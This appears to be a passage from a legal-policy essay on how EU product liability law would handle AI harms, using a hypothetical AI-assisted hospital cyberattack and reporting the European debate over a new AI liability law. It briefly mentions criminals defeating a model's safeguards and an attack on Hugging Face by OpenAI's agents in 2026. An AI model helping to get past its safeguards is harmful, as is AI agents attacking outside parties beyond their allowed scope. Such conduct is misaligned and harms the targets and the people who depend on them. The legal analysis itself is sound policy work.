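The Product Liability Directive is better for the sunbather in most respects, but the AI Liability Directive would have helped her more if the city was to blame.

### A catastrophe in Europe

Suppose the hospital cyberattack takes place in several EU countries and kills 300 patients. Their families could sue the model's developer under the Product Liability Directive where national law lets relatives claim. If the developer was outside the EU, they could also sue any importer or authorized representative it had in the EU. The hospitals could not recover the cost of their computers because they used them only for work.

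The criminal's role would not reduce the developer's liability if the model was defective. This rule is clearer than the American law of proximate cause, but the families would still have to prove the defect. The presumption for obvious malfunctions probably would not help them, because the directive's preamble links foreseeable use to lawful behavior. The families could argue that a well-known trick for defeating the model's safeguards was a security flaw, but the developer could reply that a model able to write code is not defective just because a criminal misuses it. The families might have an easier case against the maker of the hospitals' software if the malware exploited a flaw in it.

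The damages might be much lower than in the American version of the case. Each country decides how to calculate them, and the directive requires compensation for material losses, such as lost income. If each family lost €500,000 in financial support, the developer would owe €150 million, plus any damages for grief that national law allowed. The €150 million is a small fraction of the American $3 billion, so the developer would have less reason to prevent the attack. Neither directive provides for punitive damages after a near miss.

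Compensation would have to come from the developer, its insurers and any other liable company, but the directive does not require insurance. It forbids member states to cap what a company owes victims, so no member state could adopt Trout's limit on developers' liability for these claims. Unlimited liability still leaves the judgment-proof problem, since victims may go unpaid if the liable companies lack the assets or insurance to cover the harm.

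Member states may set up funds for victims who cannot collect from an insolvent company, preferably without using public money. Because these funds are optional, people injured in the same disaster could receive very different amounts depending on where they lived. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that the worst AI disasters would exceed any single country's ability to respond, and considers international compensation funds. She does not propose a specific design because she sees little prospect of governments agreeing on one.

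### Calls for a new law

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 revived the European debate. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the Product Liability Directive, which does not allow claims by companies. Even an individual victim might have had no claim. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the EU market or into service there, and this defence could cover agents still in testing.

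In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the law to cover testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The AI Act can prevent harm and punish violations, but it does not compensate victims.

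The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also considers the AI Act sufficient, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. Uuk described the lawmakers' concerns about gaps in the law. The institute, which wrote the ARCH Act, has no documented role in the new European proposals, and neither do the scholars in Open Philanthropy's network.
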